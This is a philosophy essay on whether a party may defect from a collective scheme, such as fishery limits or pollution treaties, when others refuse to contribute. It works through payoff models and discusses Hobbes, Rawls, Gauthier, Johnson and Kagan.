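# When others refuse to contribute: whether one party may defect from a collective arrangement

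## What it means to defect when others do not contribute

A collective arrangement, or scheme, is a practice, agreement or treaty under which several parties each give something up to produce a shared good or avoid a shared harm. Examples include taxes that pay for a police force, catch limits in a fishery and treaties that cap pollution. In most schemes, some parties never join, or join and then cheat. Moral and political philosophers ask whether another party may stop contributing, or decline to start, because these parties will not do their part.

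Suppose five states fish the same stock of cod, which is shrinking but would recover if all five kept part of their fleets in port. One government is willing to do so but learns that the other four do not plan to. If it holds its boats back anyway, its crews lose income and foreign boats may catch the fish they leave. If it keeps its whole fleet fishing, it helps deplete a stock that all five depend on.

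To defect, as the word is used here, is to fail to do the part that a collective scheme assigns to you, whether the scheme exists or only ought to. In everyday English the word suggests desertion, but philosophers took it from game theory, where it names one of two moves and implies no moral judgment. A defector may therefore have done nothing wrong. The opposite of defecting is unilateral restraint, which means accepting the burden of restraint without assurance that others will do the same.

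### Four situations

Suppose first that all of the five states observe a treaty. If one government then secretly sends out extra boats, it breaks the rules of a scheme that works. It is a free rider, because its crews profit from fish that other crews left in the sea while it withholds its own contribution. It cannot defend itself by saying that others refuse to contribute, because they are contributing.

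A government may also leave a failing scheme, such as a treaty that is still in force but that three of its five parties have stopped observing. The government must still answer for breaking its commitment, though the treaty may no longer be able to achieve its purpose. Philosophers call it partial compliance when some parties do what morality requires and others do not. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, point out that "noncompliance" can cover any conduct that falls short of a standard, however innocent, or only wrongful conduct. The narrower sense is the useful one here. A non-complier is a party that could do its part but does not, so a state that must fish to feed its people does not count as a non-complier.

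Where no treaty exists, a government that keeps fishing as it always has is declining to restrain itself, but it breaks no rule. Garrett Cullity points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* that if nobody contributes, nobody is free riding, because there are no contributions to benefit from. The free rider *problem* remains, because each party still has an incentive to leave the work to others. In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, Baylor Johnson (2003) sees a "vast difference" between cheating on a working agreement and refusing a costly restraint that cannot be expected to succeed unless others adopt it too. It is also doubtful that "non-complier" fits such a state, since the term presupposes a requirement, and whether there is one is in dispute.

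The remaining case is a pledge that one party made alone. A government announces that it will keep its boats in port, sees nobody follow, and withdraws the pledge. The other states have broken no bargain, because they promised nothing in return. But fishing towns and foreign ministries may have made plans around the pledge, and withdrawing it would disrupt plans they would not have made if the government had said nothing.

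People who say "the others aren't doing it either" may have any of these cases in mind. The remark is false if the speaker is cheating on a working treaty. A party to a collapsing treaty can say it truthfully, but still has to explain why the others' failure to comply cancels its own promise.

### The fishery in numbers

Suppose each of five states can restrain itself, and a state that does so gives up 3 units and produces 1 unit for each of the five, itself included. If all five restrain themselves, each receives 5 and gives up 3, for a gain of 2. If none does, each stays at 0. If only one does, it receives 1 and gives up 3, ending at −2, while the other four gain 1 each, so the five together gain 2.

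Let *k* be the number of other states that restrain. A state that goes on fishing receives *k*, and a state that restrains receives *k* + 1 − 3, or *k* − 2. Each state therefore receives 2 units more by defecting, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers a deal to two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. Steven Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), ranks the payoffs from best to worst: defecting alone, universal cooperation, universal defection, cooperating alone. In the fishery these are 4, 2, 0 and −2. The fishery also meets Kuhn's three conditions for a severe many-player version: everyone gains as more parties cooperate, each party always does better by defecting,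 and each switch to cooperation raises the total.

A contribution is futile when it has no reasonable prospect of advancing the good it aims at. Lone restraint in this fishery is not futile, because it benefits the group overall, even though it leaves the restrained state worse off. A minister who says "it would achieve nothing" is therefore wrong about the facts, but could truthfully say "we would lose more than we gain."

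The same arithmetic applies as states leave the scheme. When four states restrain, each gains 1 and the lone defector gains 4. When three restrain, they break even. When only two restrain, each loses 1 and is worse off than if no state had restrained, but each one's restraint still adds 2 to the total.

### When the good needs four states

Suppose instead that the stock recovers if at least four of the five states restrain, and collapses otherwise. Recovery is worth 5 to each of the five, and each state that restrains still gives up 3. Recovery is then a threshold good, meaning that it is provided in full or not at all.

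Here a lone restrainer loses 3 and helps no one, and so does a second if nobody else joins them. The fourth restrainer also loses 3, but its restraint brings 5 to every state and raises the group's total to 13. A fifth adds nothing to the recovery and lowers the total to 10.

If every state knows what the others will do, the only stable outcomes are that no state restrains itself or that exactly four do. Kuhn describes the same pattern among people who support the same candidate but would each rather not vote. A supporter who cannot predict the turnout may stay at home, reasoning that one more vote will not be enough if few others vote and will not be needed if many do. Restraint benefits a state only if the chance that *exactly* three others will restrain themselves is above 60 per cent (3 divided by 5). If the other four decide independently, each with the same probability, that chance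 never rises above about 42 per cent, so a state that considers only its own gain will not restrain itself unless the parties can communicate. For the five states together, which gain 25 from recovery, a state's restraint is worthwhile once that chance exceeds 12 per cent.

The redundant fifth state collects 5 without restraining itself, while the others net 2. No one would be better off if it did restrain itself, but the totals do not settle whether its conduct is fair. According to Cullity's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that harmless free riding of this sort is wrong because it is unfair, since the free rider claims a privilege that it relies on others not to take.

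### When the good needs all five

With the threshold changed again, recovery requires all five states to restrain. If the other four restrain, a state gets 2 by restraining and 0 by fishing. If even one of the four fishes, the state loses 3 by restraining and nothing by fishing. No state can now gain by leaving the work to others. A state that doesn't restrain is held back by doubt about the rest. It lacks assurance, meaning good reason to believe that enough others will contribute.

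Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hume's example, which Cullity quotes, is a meadow that two neighbours agree to drain. Each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, so they manage it. A thousand neighbours would not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the others. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, the economist Amartya Sen (1967) named the second structure the isolation paradox, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, and the first the assurance problem, in which each does better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates.

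| Other states restraining | Basic fishery: restrain / defect | Four must restrain: restrain / defect | All five must restrain: restrain / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 / 0 | −3 / 0 | −3 / 0 |
| 1 | −1 / 1 | −3 / 0 | −3 / 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 2 | −3 / 0 | −3 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 0 | −3 / 0 |
| 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 0 |

Restraint is worthwhile for a state only if there is a better than 60 per cent chance that all four others will also show restraint. If the others decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least about 88 per cent likely to do so. If each is only 50 per cent likely, the chance that all four will is one in sixteen.

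Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, remarks that a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem. In the basic fishery, a conditional commitment, which binds a party to contribute if specified others do, can do this. If a treaty takes effect only once all five governments have ratified it, and if states keep treaties that are in force, each government gains 2 if all five ratify and 0 otherwise.

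### The facts on which the dispute turns

Much of the disagreement about defection is about which version of the example fits a real case. In a real fishery the payoffs are not given in advance, and a government that wants to keep fishing has a motive to believe that its own restraint would be futile.

One such fact is whether the act harms anyone by itself. In the basic fishery, each refusal leaves every other state 1 unit worse off than restraint would have, but in the threshold version, a refusal leaves the others no worse off if nobody else is restraining. Johnson reasons from a pasture where the animals do damage in total but no single herder's animals do. His payoff table includes a small loss for each animal added, so "harmless" there has to mean too small to count. Whether the act itself does harm matters because a duty not to harm does not normally lapse when others do harm, just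 as murder does not become permissible because it is common.

An agreement gives the other parties a claim to performance, and it can also change the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 units would make restraint the better choice in the basic fishery. But enforcement uses up resources, so the parties would still end up with less than if all had restrained themselves without threats.

In Johnson's account, the size of the sacrifice matters for two reasons. A small sacrifice is easier to ask of someone when the odds of success are slim, and others are more likely to match it. Some sacrifices also leave the party that makes them vulnerable. Philip Pettit, as Kuhn reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a free rider from a "foul dealer", whose defection leaves cooperators worse off than if no one had cooperated. Pettit's main example is disarmament, where a lone holdout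 can subjugate the rest. A single defector in the basic fishery is not a foul dealer, because the four who restrain their fishing are still better off than if no one had.

What restraint achieves depends on how others respond. Fish are a rival good, since a cod that one state catches is gone for the rest, and other crews can take what it spares. Leakage is the part of one party's restraint that is undone because others increase the restrained activity in response. If leakage cancels more than two fifths of the 5 units that lone restraint produces, the shared benefit no longer covers the 3 units the restrainer gives up (leaving aside what the other crews earn from the extra catch). In the extreme case, called replacement, other boats take everything the restrainer leaves, and the stock ends up exactly where it would have been. Carbon emissions can leak too, because lower demand for fuel in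 one place can lower its price elsewhere. This counts against Johnson's view that emissions differ from grazing because no one has an incentive to emit more when a neighbour emits less. Restraint can also lead others to restrain themselves. In the basic fishery, a state whose example brings in two others recovers its whole loss, and one that brings in three gains 1.

It also matters how failure would affect third parties, who have a stake in the scheme but aren't asked to contribute, such as coastal villagers without trawlers or the next generation. Cullity finds it hard to say who is treated unfairly when all the users of a resource overuse it together. Later generations, however, can complain that their predecessors took more than a fair share of something that could have lasted. Counting the benefits to third parties also makes it worth contributing at longer odds. If recovery in the four-state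 version were worth another 25 units to outsiders, a 6 per cent chance of being the decisive fourth contributor would be enough to justify contributing.

### Five views

Philosophers who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what the willing government should do. Some hold that others' refusal releases it, because a duty to contribute binds only among parties who honour it. Others, including Johnson, hold more narrowly that no one owes a futile sacrifice. A third view, which Johnson calls the standard answer and rejects, is that each party must act as everyone should, even if no one else does. Defenders of fair shares hold that each party owes what its fair share would be if everyone contributed, but need not give more to make up for those who contribute less. On the last view, each party must stay willing to do its part together with whoever else is willing.

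## The view that others' refusal releases you

The first of the five views is based on reciprocity. A party restrains itself in exchange for similar restraint by others, so it owes them nothing if they refuse. The classic argument for this view appeals to survival. Later philosophers defended it on grounds of fairness and of self-interest, and how far a party is released depends on the justification.

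### Hobbes on keeping faith alone

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagines people living without government. Anyone can kill anyone else, and each person has a right to do whatever he judges will keep him alive. Even people who would be content with what they have need to attack first, because they cannot trust their neighbours. They all have reason to seek peace, and from this Hobbes derives a second "law of nature", a rule that reason discovers for preserving life. Under this law, a person should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up the right to do anything he likes and keep only as much freedom against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others keep their right, he has no reason to give up his, because doing so would expose him "to prey, which no man is bound to".

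Hobbes later extends this condition to all the laws of nature. They always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so a person must want people to observe them and sincerely try to bring that about. But they do not always bind *in foro externo*, or in act. Someone who is honest and accommodating where nobody else is would "make himself a prey to others" and ensure his own ruin, which would defeat the purpose of rules meant to preserve life. However, someone who breaks the laws despite having enough security that others will observe them is seeking war.

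Others' refusal therefore suspends the duty to act, but not the duty to want peace and work for it. This remaining duty resembles the one in Donald Regan's later cooperative utilitarianism. Hobbes even says that a person can break a law of nature by an act that conforms to it, if his purpose was contrary to it. By the same reasoning, a government is at fault if it is secretly pleased that its rivals' refusal saves it money, even if it may lawfully refuse too.

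Agreements follow the same pattern. Hobbes calls a contract a covenant when at least one side is to perform later and must be trusted to do so. If neither side has performed and no power can compel them, the covenant becomes void "upon any reasonable suspicion", since whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. People who cite Hobbes for the right to defect tend to leave out his restriction that the suspicion must come from something that happened after the covenant, such as a new sign that the other side does not mean to perform. He reasons that a danger that did not stop a person from promising cannot excuse him from performing. He likewise denies that one may break faith with people who habitually break faith with others, because a fault serious enough to cancel the covenant should have prevented it. Once a government can enforce covenants, the fear is no longer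 reasonable, and the party that agreed to go first must do so.

The hardest case for Hobbes is a covenant that the other side has already kept. A character he calls the Foole claims that breaking it is reasonable whenever doing so benefits the person who breaks it. The Foole cannot say he fears that the other side will break its word, so Hobbes has to show that the breach is against the Foole's own interest. He first argues that one must judge an act by what the person doing it could foresee, so a lucky outcome does not make a reckless breach reasonable. He then argues that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who declares it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in an alliance only if his allies make a mistake, and he cannot count on that.

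The obvious reply is that the Foole could cheat once and in secret, so that his allies learn nothing about him. Hobbes can still say that the risk of discovery is never worth taking, but this is convincing mainly because exclusion from the alliance means death. The argument is weaker for a firm, which may lose only a contract if its partners catch it cheating.

The same dependence on mortal danger limits the argument for release. *Leviathan* excuses people from keeping faith alone because doing so would ruin them, but most collective schemes ask for something smaller, such as money or convenience. Hobbes notices a similar difference between kings and individuals. He says that kings have always faced one another like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies along their frontiers, but that this does not cause the misery individuals suffer without a government, because it protects their subjects'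 work. A state that cuts its pollution alone pays more than its neighbours but does not become their prey. Extending the release to such cases requires a further premise, for instance that it is wrong to make willing contributors bear the burden that others shirk.

David Hume comes closer to that premise. In *Of the origin of government*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he asks why people break the rules of justice when they know that society depends on them. He answers that a small gain today moves them more than a large loss later. One person's breach then tempts the next person to imitate it and gives him a new reason to do so, since he would be "the cully of my integrity", or the dupe of his own honesty, if he alone accepted a severe restraint. His complaint is about being taken advantage of, not about a threat to his life.

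Hume probably does not mean to justify the person who joins others in breaking the rules, though. He is explaining how order decays, and he describes the tendency behind it as an infirmity dangerous to society. His remedy is to give a few people, the magistrates, an immediate interest in making everyone keep the rules. On this account, the person who fears being a dupe has a reason to defect, but Hume does not say that the reason is sufficient.

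In his 1986 study of Hobbes's moral theory, Gregory Kavka called this ethic the copper rule: treat others as they treat you. The name fits Hobbes's second law better than Hobbes's own description of it as the golden rule of the Gospels, which is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. The Gospel rule has no condition about what others are actually willing to do. The copper rule gives no guidance to a party that must move first, and it is hard to apply to a group in which some have contributed and some have not.

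### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from that restraint. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play in a 1964 essay, and added that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits. On this principle, a party owes its contribution to the people who have already contributed.

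Suppose twenty workshops draw water from a river and discharge waste into it. A settling tank costs a workshop 6 units a year, and each tank cleans the water by an amount worth half a unit to every workshop. If all twenty install tanks, each receives 10 units and pays 6. If none does, each gains nothing, and a workshop that installs one alone loses 5.5 units.

When eighteen of the other nineteen workshops have tanks, the twentieth already receives 9 units from them. The one refusal does not excuse it from contributing, because it owes its contribution to the eighteen and the refuser cannot cancel that debt. Fair play therefore counts against defection in a scheme that mostly works. The refuser has no claim on anyone, but no workshop can clean the water for the eighteen without also cleaning it for the refuser.

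The case is different when only three others have tanks. The workshop receives 1.5 units from them, and installing its own tank would cost 6 units and give each of them half a unit. It owes the three something, but a tank would cost it far more than they would gain. It could better repay them by sharing the cost of their tanks, or by offering to install its own if eight more workshops do the same. When eleven others have contributed, the workshop receives 5.5 units from them, and its own tank would return the same amount to them at a net cost of 5.5, after counting its own cleaner water.

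If the water becomes usable only when most workshops have tanks, the first three to install them have given the others no benefit. On Hart's wording, nobody owes them anything, however much they have spent. This is an awkward result for a principle about fairness, since it leaves the people who behaved best without a claim.

A party that refuses to contribute may lose its claim on the others without releasing them from their duty. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, develops Rawls's idea that cooperation involves reciprocity, so that everyone who does their part benefits by an agreed standard. He argues that participants in a genuinely cooperative scheme answer to one another, and he compares a firm whose workers set the rules and may each demand that the others keep them with one whose workers answer only to management. May also distinguishes having the standing to demand that someone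 perform a duty from being owed that duty. If that is right, a workshop without a tank may have no standing to complain about a neighbour's waste, but the neighbour may still have a duty to treat it.

### Where Rawls limits release

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls no longer relied on fair play alone. He held that everyone also has a natural duty of justice, which is "natural" because it applies whatever people have promised or accepted. Valentini reports in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* that this duty requires people to uphold and obey the just institutions they live under, and to help bring about just arrangements where there are none yet. Rawls held that the second requirement applies only when the burden on oneself is not too great.

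He also took seriously the worry that others will not contribute. He thought that even people with a sense of justice do their part believing that others will do theirs, and may hold back if they have reason to suspect otherwise. His solution to this problem of assurance was a public system of rules and penalties, which can be necessary even where everyone is willing to contribute, because it lets each person know that the others will comply.

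Together these ideas limit how far others' refusal releases you. A few defaulters do not free anyone else from a just institution that works, but if no such institution exists, the lack of assurance changes what the duty requires. Valentini gives the example of a society that taxes the well-off too little. Justice does not require rich people to make up the shortfall voluntarily, but it does require them to campaign for a better tax law. On this reasoning, a workshop whose neighbours refuse to install tanks may keep its money for now, but it ought to press for a common rule.

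Valentini also argues that this fallback is weaker than it looks, because people default on reform too. She holds that if others' expected non-compliance makes doing one's fair share of reform foreseeably pointless, "one is permitted to do nothing". The natural duty of justice then demands least in the most unjust conditions. Her argument rests on the pointlessness of the effort and not on reciprocity, so it would not release a reformer who could succeed alone, even if nobody else contributed.

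She thinks people in such conditions still have a duty of beneficence, a duty to help others out of their own resources. In her example, a woman named Jenny ought to give food to a man named Carl. If Carl has paid Jenny's company to deliver his meals, he can demand the food, and others may force her to supply it. If he is a malnourished stranger whom she meets abroad, she would do wrong to ignore him, but he can only ask. So when others' default turns a duty of justice into one of beneficence, the people who need help keep some protection but lose the right to demand that help.

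### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to show that reciprocity is rational even for someone with no moral feelings. He compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act that serves him best, given what others do. A constrained maximiser does his part in a fair joint arrangement if he expects the others to do theirs, even when he could gain by cheating. Otherwise he pursues his own interest. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both may answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection until the last round. In that round, when no one can retaliate, only the constrained maximiser still cooperates, provided he believes his partner is also a constrained maximiser.

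In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh divides the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with similarly disposed agents, because having it brings the highest utility one can practically attain. Second, it is rational for someone who has acquired this disposition to act on it.

The first step depends on how well agents can read one another. Gauthier supposes that they are "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions fairly reliably but make mistakes. Let the payoff be 1 for cheating a partner who cooperates and 0 for cooperating with a partner who cheats. Let *u″* be the payoff when both cooperate and *u′* the payoff when neither does, with 0 < *u′* < *u″* < 1. Three probabilities complete the model:

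- *r* is the chance that the next agent one meets is a constrained maximiser.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and so cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for a cooperator, while the straightforward one sees through him and exploits him.

In every other case, neither cooperates and each gets *u′*. A constrained maximiser therefore starts from *u′*, gains *u″* − *u′* with probability *rp*, and loses the whole of *u′* with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. His expected payoff is

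*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from *u′*. He gains 1 − *u′* when he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits him, which happens with probability *rq*, so he can expect

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

The constrained maximiser does better if his first sum is larger. Removing *u′* from both sides and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

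The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the losses from trusting the wrong people, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

With *u′* = 1/3, *u″* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must exceed 3*q*. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 60 per cent of the time, they do better than straightforward maximisers as long as they are exploited in less than 20 per cent of their meetings with them. At 20 per cent, both kinds of agent expect a payoff of 0.4. At 10 per cent, constrained maximisers expect about 0.42 and straightforward maximisers about 0.37.

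For these payoffs the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*. So *p*/*q* has to exceed 7/3 if three agents in four are constrained maximisers, 5 if one in four is, and 11 if one in ten is. In the last case, even if constrained maximisers always recognised one another, they would have reason to remain constrained maximisers only if cheats exploited them in fewer than one in eleven encounters. On this theory, a constrained maximiser owes nothing to a partner whom he expects to cheat, and if enough people cheat, he no longer has reason to be a constrained maximiser.

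Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds it defective as an account of strategic choice. He argues that it applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This newcomer takes *r*, the share of cooperators, as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they all choose. MacIntosh's second step is also open to doubt. When the time comes to act, a constrained maximiser whom others have recognised as one can get 1 by cheating and only *u″* by keeping his word, and Gauthier must explain why keeping it is rational then. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing his theory in terms of constrained maximisation.

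The model is also a limited guide to collective schemes because its agents meet in pairs, so they can cooperate with reliable partners and refuse the rest. A workshop cannot choose in this way, because its tank cleans the river for everybody. It must either contribute to the whole group, including the unreliable members, or not contribute at all.

### How many refusals are enough

If "when others are so too" meant that *all* others must be willing, a single refusal would release everyone. Hobbes does not need so strict a reading, because what he requires is security. He says that the number of people who must band together for defence depends on the strength of the enemy they fear. By analogy, enough parties comply when those who do can safely continue. Treaty lawyers make a comparable judgment when they ask whether a breach is "material".

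In the workshop case, one natural test releases contributors once they would be better off with no scheme. With nineteen tanks in place, each contributor still gains 3.5 units, and with twelve, each breaks even. The first eight refusals therefore release nobody, but the ninth releases all eleven remaining contributors at once, since each now loses half a unit. The test thus makes the scheme fragile once many have refused, and it encourages each party to overstate its costs to be released sooner.

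One could instead hold that each refusal slightly reduces what the others owe. This fits the idea that each party owes a debt to those who contribute, which shrinks as they become fewer. But a party either installs a tank or doesn't, and many other contributions are equally hard to divide, so a party whose debt has fallen by half still has to decide whether to install one.

### Refusals that a party suspects or helped to cause

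Parties often say that others have refused when they are only predicting that they will. A workshop says that its neighbours "won't" install tanks when the neighbours have not yet decided. Hobbes requires the suspicion that others won't perform to be reasonable, and between parties to a covenant he requires it to rest on a new fact. But he also says that in the state of nature people judge for themselves whether their fears are just. This makes the requirement much weaker, especially in a large group like Hume's thousand neighbours, who each want an excuse.

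The problem would remain even if everyone were honest. Suppose that two willing parties each hold back because each suspects that the other will. Neither has refused, yet both can claim release. In Gauthier's formula, if *p* is 60 per cent, neither agent cooperates in 40 per cent of meetings between two who were both ready to. A rule that lets suspicion release a party can therefore cause the default that the parties suspected. Hobbes is better read as excusing a party that holds back out of suspicion only if it has tried to remove that suspicion, because the duty to seek peace persists and he describes it as one of "unfeigned and constant endeavour". On this reading, suspicion does not excuse a workshop that has never asked its neighbours what they intend.

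The same consideration counts against a party that caused the refusals it cites. If a workshop announces that it will never install a tank, and five others then drop their plans, the workshop could have supported the scheme but instead helped cause the five refusals. Cases in which everyone has contributed a little to the decline are harder. On Hume's account, each breach gives the next person a reason for another, so in a scheme that has decayed over years, hardly anybody can point to refusals that their own conduct did not help cause. Denying release to all who contributed to the decline would deny it to almost everyone. A more workable rule would depend on whether a party defaulted before the refusals it complains of, and whether it has offered to resume its part if the others do.

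### The victim who owed nothing

Suppose a village downstream drinks from the river but has no workshops, and so no waste to treat. When half the workshops refuse to install tanks, another decides that their refusal releases it from installing one, and its waste keeps flowing into the village's water.

Reciprocity does not support this decision. Under the copper rule, a party treats others as they treat it, and the villagers have done nothing to the workshop. Under fair play, contributors have claims, but the villagers never contributed, so whatever protects them has some other source, which a workshop cannot cancel by defaulting. The refusals cancel, at most, what the workshop owed to those who refused.

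Hobbes avoids this difficulty only by denying that the villagers had a claim. In his theory, a person can injure only someone with whom he has a covenant. If a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant keeps it, the stranger suffers the damage, but the servant injures only the master. The villagers would be in the stranger's position. Once a state exists, however, even Hobbes gives outsiders more protection. Private people may then forgive one another's debts but not robberies, because robbery and violence also wrong the commonwealth. Other people's robberies certainly cannot excuse one's own under such a rule, since even the victim's forgiveness cannot.

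Gauthier does recognise a constraint that holds before any bargain. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, quotes his version of a condition that goes back to John Locke, which forbids a person to make others worse off unless he would otherwise end up worse off himself. Failing to improve someone's situation does not count as worsening it, so a workshop may decline to pay for removing its rivals' waste, but it may not simply add its own. The exception weakens the constraint, because a workshop that would lose its customers to cheaper and dirtier rivals if it paid for a tank can claim that it pollutes only to avoid worsening its own position. The villagers then lose their protection because the rivals defaulted. To prevent this, the exception would have to cover only losses that the villagers themselves would inflict.

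The rivals' conduct can also matter in another way. To judge whether one party worsens another's situation, Gauthier compares that situation with what the other could have expected in the first party's absence. If the remaining workshops already make the water undrinkable, the villagers would be no better off without this one, so by that measure it does them no harm. The workshop is then arguing that its own restraint would make no difference, which is a separate issue from what anyone owes to people who refuse.

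## The view that no one owes a futile sacrifice

On the second of the five views, nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that would achieve nothing, however well or badly the others have behaved. A workshop that says its restraint would make no difference could say the same if its neighbours were too poor to buy settling tanks, or if the rest of the dirt came from a natural spring.

### Johnson's argument

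Johnson takes his example of an overgrazed pasture from a story the ecologist Garrett Hardin told in 1968 about herders who share land without any rules for its use.

1. No one herder's use harms the pasture. Only the total does.
2. A herder's only reason to cut back is therefore to prevent the harm that the total does.
3. Without an agreement, a herder who cuts back alone has no reasonable prospect of preventing that harm.
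4. So no herder has a duty to cut back alone.
5. An agreement could save the pasture, and everyone has some duty to promote the common good. Each herder must therefore work for an agreement, and must keep it once it is in force.

A payoff table supports the third step. X is the number of animals on the pasture, and each animal is worth 1 to its owner.

| The herder's choice | Cost to the herder | Benefit to the herder |
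|---|---|---|
| Add an animal | 1/X | 1 |
| Remove an animal | 1 | 1/X |

With 1,000 animals on the pasture, a herder who adds one gains 1 and loses a thousandth. A herder who removes one loses 1 and gets back a thousandth, and any neighbour can add another in its place. All the herders face the same payoffs and know it, so none can expect enough others to remove animals too. Taken literally, the table understates the problem. A loss of 1/X on each of X animals adds up to 1, the value of the new animal, so the herders as a group would break even. For overgrazing to leave the group worse off, each new animal must cause a total loss greater than 1, say 3/X for every animal on the pasture.

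Johnson does not think ruin is inevitable. In the basic model, herders care only about what they get from the pasture and can communicate only by changing the size of their herds. Real herders have other motives and can talk. One who quietly sells a few cows gives up the advantage of talking, because his neighbours learn only that there is more grass.

The duty to organise is what Kant called an imperfect duty, which requires some effort without fixing how much. Organising may seem as hopeless as selling cows, since each herder would rather leave it to someone else. Johnson answers that nobody can take the results of organising the way a neighbour can take spared grass, and that an organiser can inform, persuade and propose penalties. This removes only one obstacle, because, as Julia Nefsky notes in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, it is also hard to believe that one more signature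 on a petition or one more marcher at a protest will change a government's decision. The third step of Johnson's argument may then undermine the duty in the fifth, much as Valentini found that others' default can release people from working for reform. Johnson can reply that talking to others demands less than giving up a cow and is more likely to spread, which is convincing for twenty herders but much less so for a citizen of a large country.

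Johnson also gives three reasons for cutting back alone even though nobody has to. Doing something concrete can keep up a person's spirits for slower political work. Cutting back can also be a form of "pioneering", since people who live without a car learn where buses are most needed. And many people dismiss a campaigner who ignores the limits he proposes, so restraint may make him more persuasive. (Marion Hourdequin replied that integrity requires such restraint whether or not it persuades anyone.) However, Johnson thinks cutting back can be wrong if it severely deprives a person's family or takes the place of organising.

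Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) reached a similar conclusion about climate change in *It's Not My Fault*. He considers a Sunday drive, just for fun, in a car that uses a lot of fuel. He tests the drive against many moral principles and finds no plausible one that condemns it, although he thinks that governments must act and that citizens should press them to. His case is harder to defend than Johnson's, because the driver would lose little by staying at home. Mark Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, agrees that individuals need not make costly cuts in their emissions, but objects that Sinnott-Armstrong's defence relies on denying that one person's emissions play any causal role in harming people.

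### The pebbles

Johnson tests his argument on a case in which people are throwing pebbles onto a growing pile on an innocent person. No single pebble hurts him, but the pile will crush him, and no thrower can save him just by stopping. The first four steps of his argument seem to imply that each person may throw, which almost nobody believes.

Johnson replies by naming three features of a typical commons that the pebble case may lack. Restraint requires a considerable sacrifice, it encourages others to take more and so rewards the less scrupulous, and no agreement is in place to prevent the harm. He then adds these features to the pebble case one at a time. If a dictator threatens to imprison or kill anyone who refuses, Johnson would admire those who refuse and tend to excuse those who throw. If the dictator instead pays for each pebble, so that others pick up and throw whatever a refuser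 drops, Johnson does not accept greed as an excuse, but he sympathises with people who cannot feed their families without the money. He thinks a large sacrifice reduces the obligation but does not by itself remove it.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the missing agreement. Johnson counts widely shared moral beliefs as collective agreements, and people already agree that one should not contribute to the death of the innocent. No such agreement protects a commons that has only recently come under threat, because its users have always been free to do as they liked there.

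This reply has two weaknesses. First, an agreement is supposed to matter because it gives restraint a chance of success, but when nearly everyone is already throwing pebbles, one more refusal saves nobody. If throwing is still wrong, it must be for another reason, such as that the thrower takes part in a killing. Second, the shared belief that one must not contribute to innocent deaths is very general. If smoke from ten thousand chimneys kills people downwind, that belief seems to cover chimneys as well as pebbles, even without a treaty. Johnson can say that most people do not yet see chimneys that way. But a village that had always stoned strangers would not see its pebbles that way either, and its customs would not make the stoning permissible.

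The pebble case shows that futility is not a general excuse, but it does not defeat the argument about Hardin's herders, who harm one another, run the same risk they impose, and could lose their living by stopping. When the harm falls on outsiders, as it does on the village downstream from the workshops, the pointlessness of refusing does not settle whether one may join in. Much then depends on what a person would lose by refusing, and someone who would lose little has a weak defence.

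### One chance in *n*

The premise that a single act makes no difference may be false. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. His example is a shopper who buys a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher orders another crate of 25 only after selling about 25 birds, so most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who does not know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one bird, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken individually.

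The size of the crate does not change the expected harm of an act. Suppose harm comes in steps of *n* acts, and each step does harm *nh*. Each act then has a 1/*n* chance of triggering a step, so its expected harm is *h*. If *n* acts together do harm *H* and good *g*, each has an expected value of (*g* − *H*)/*n*, which is negative whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

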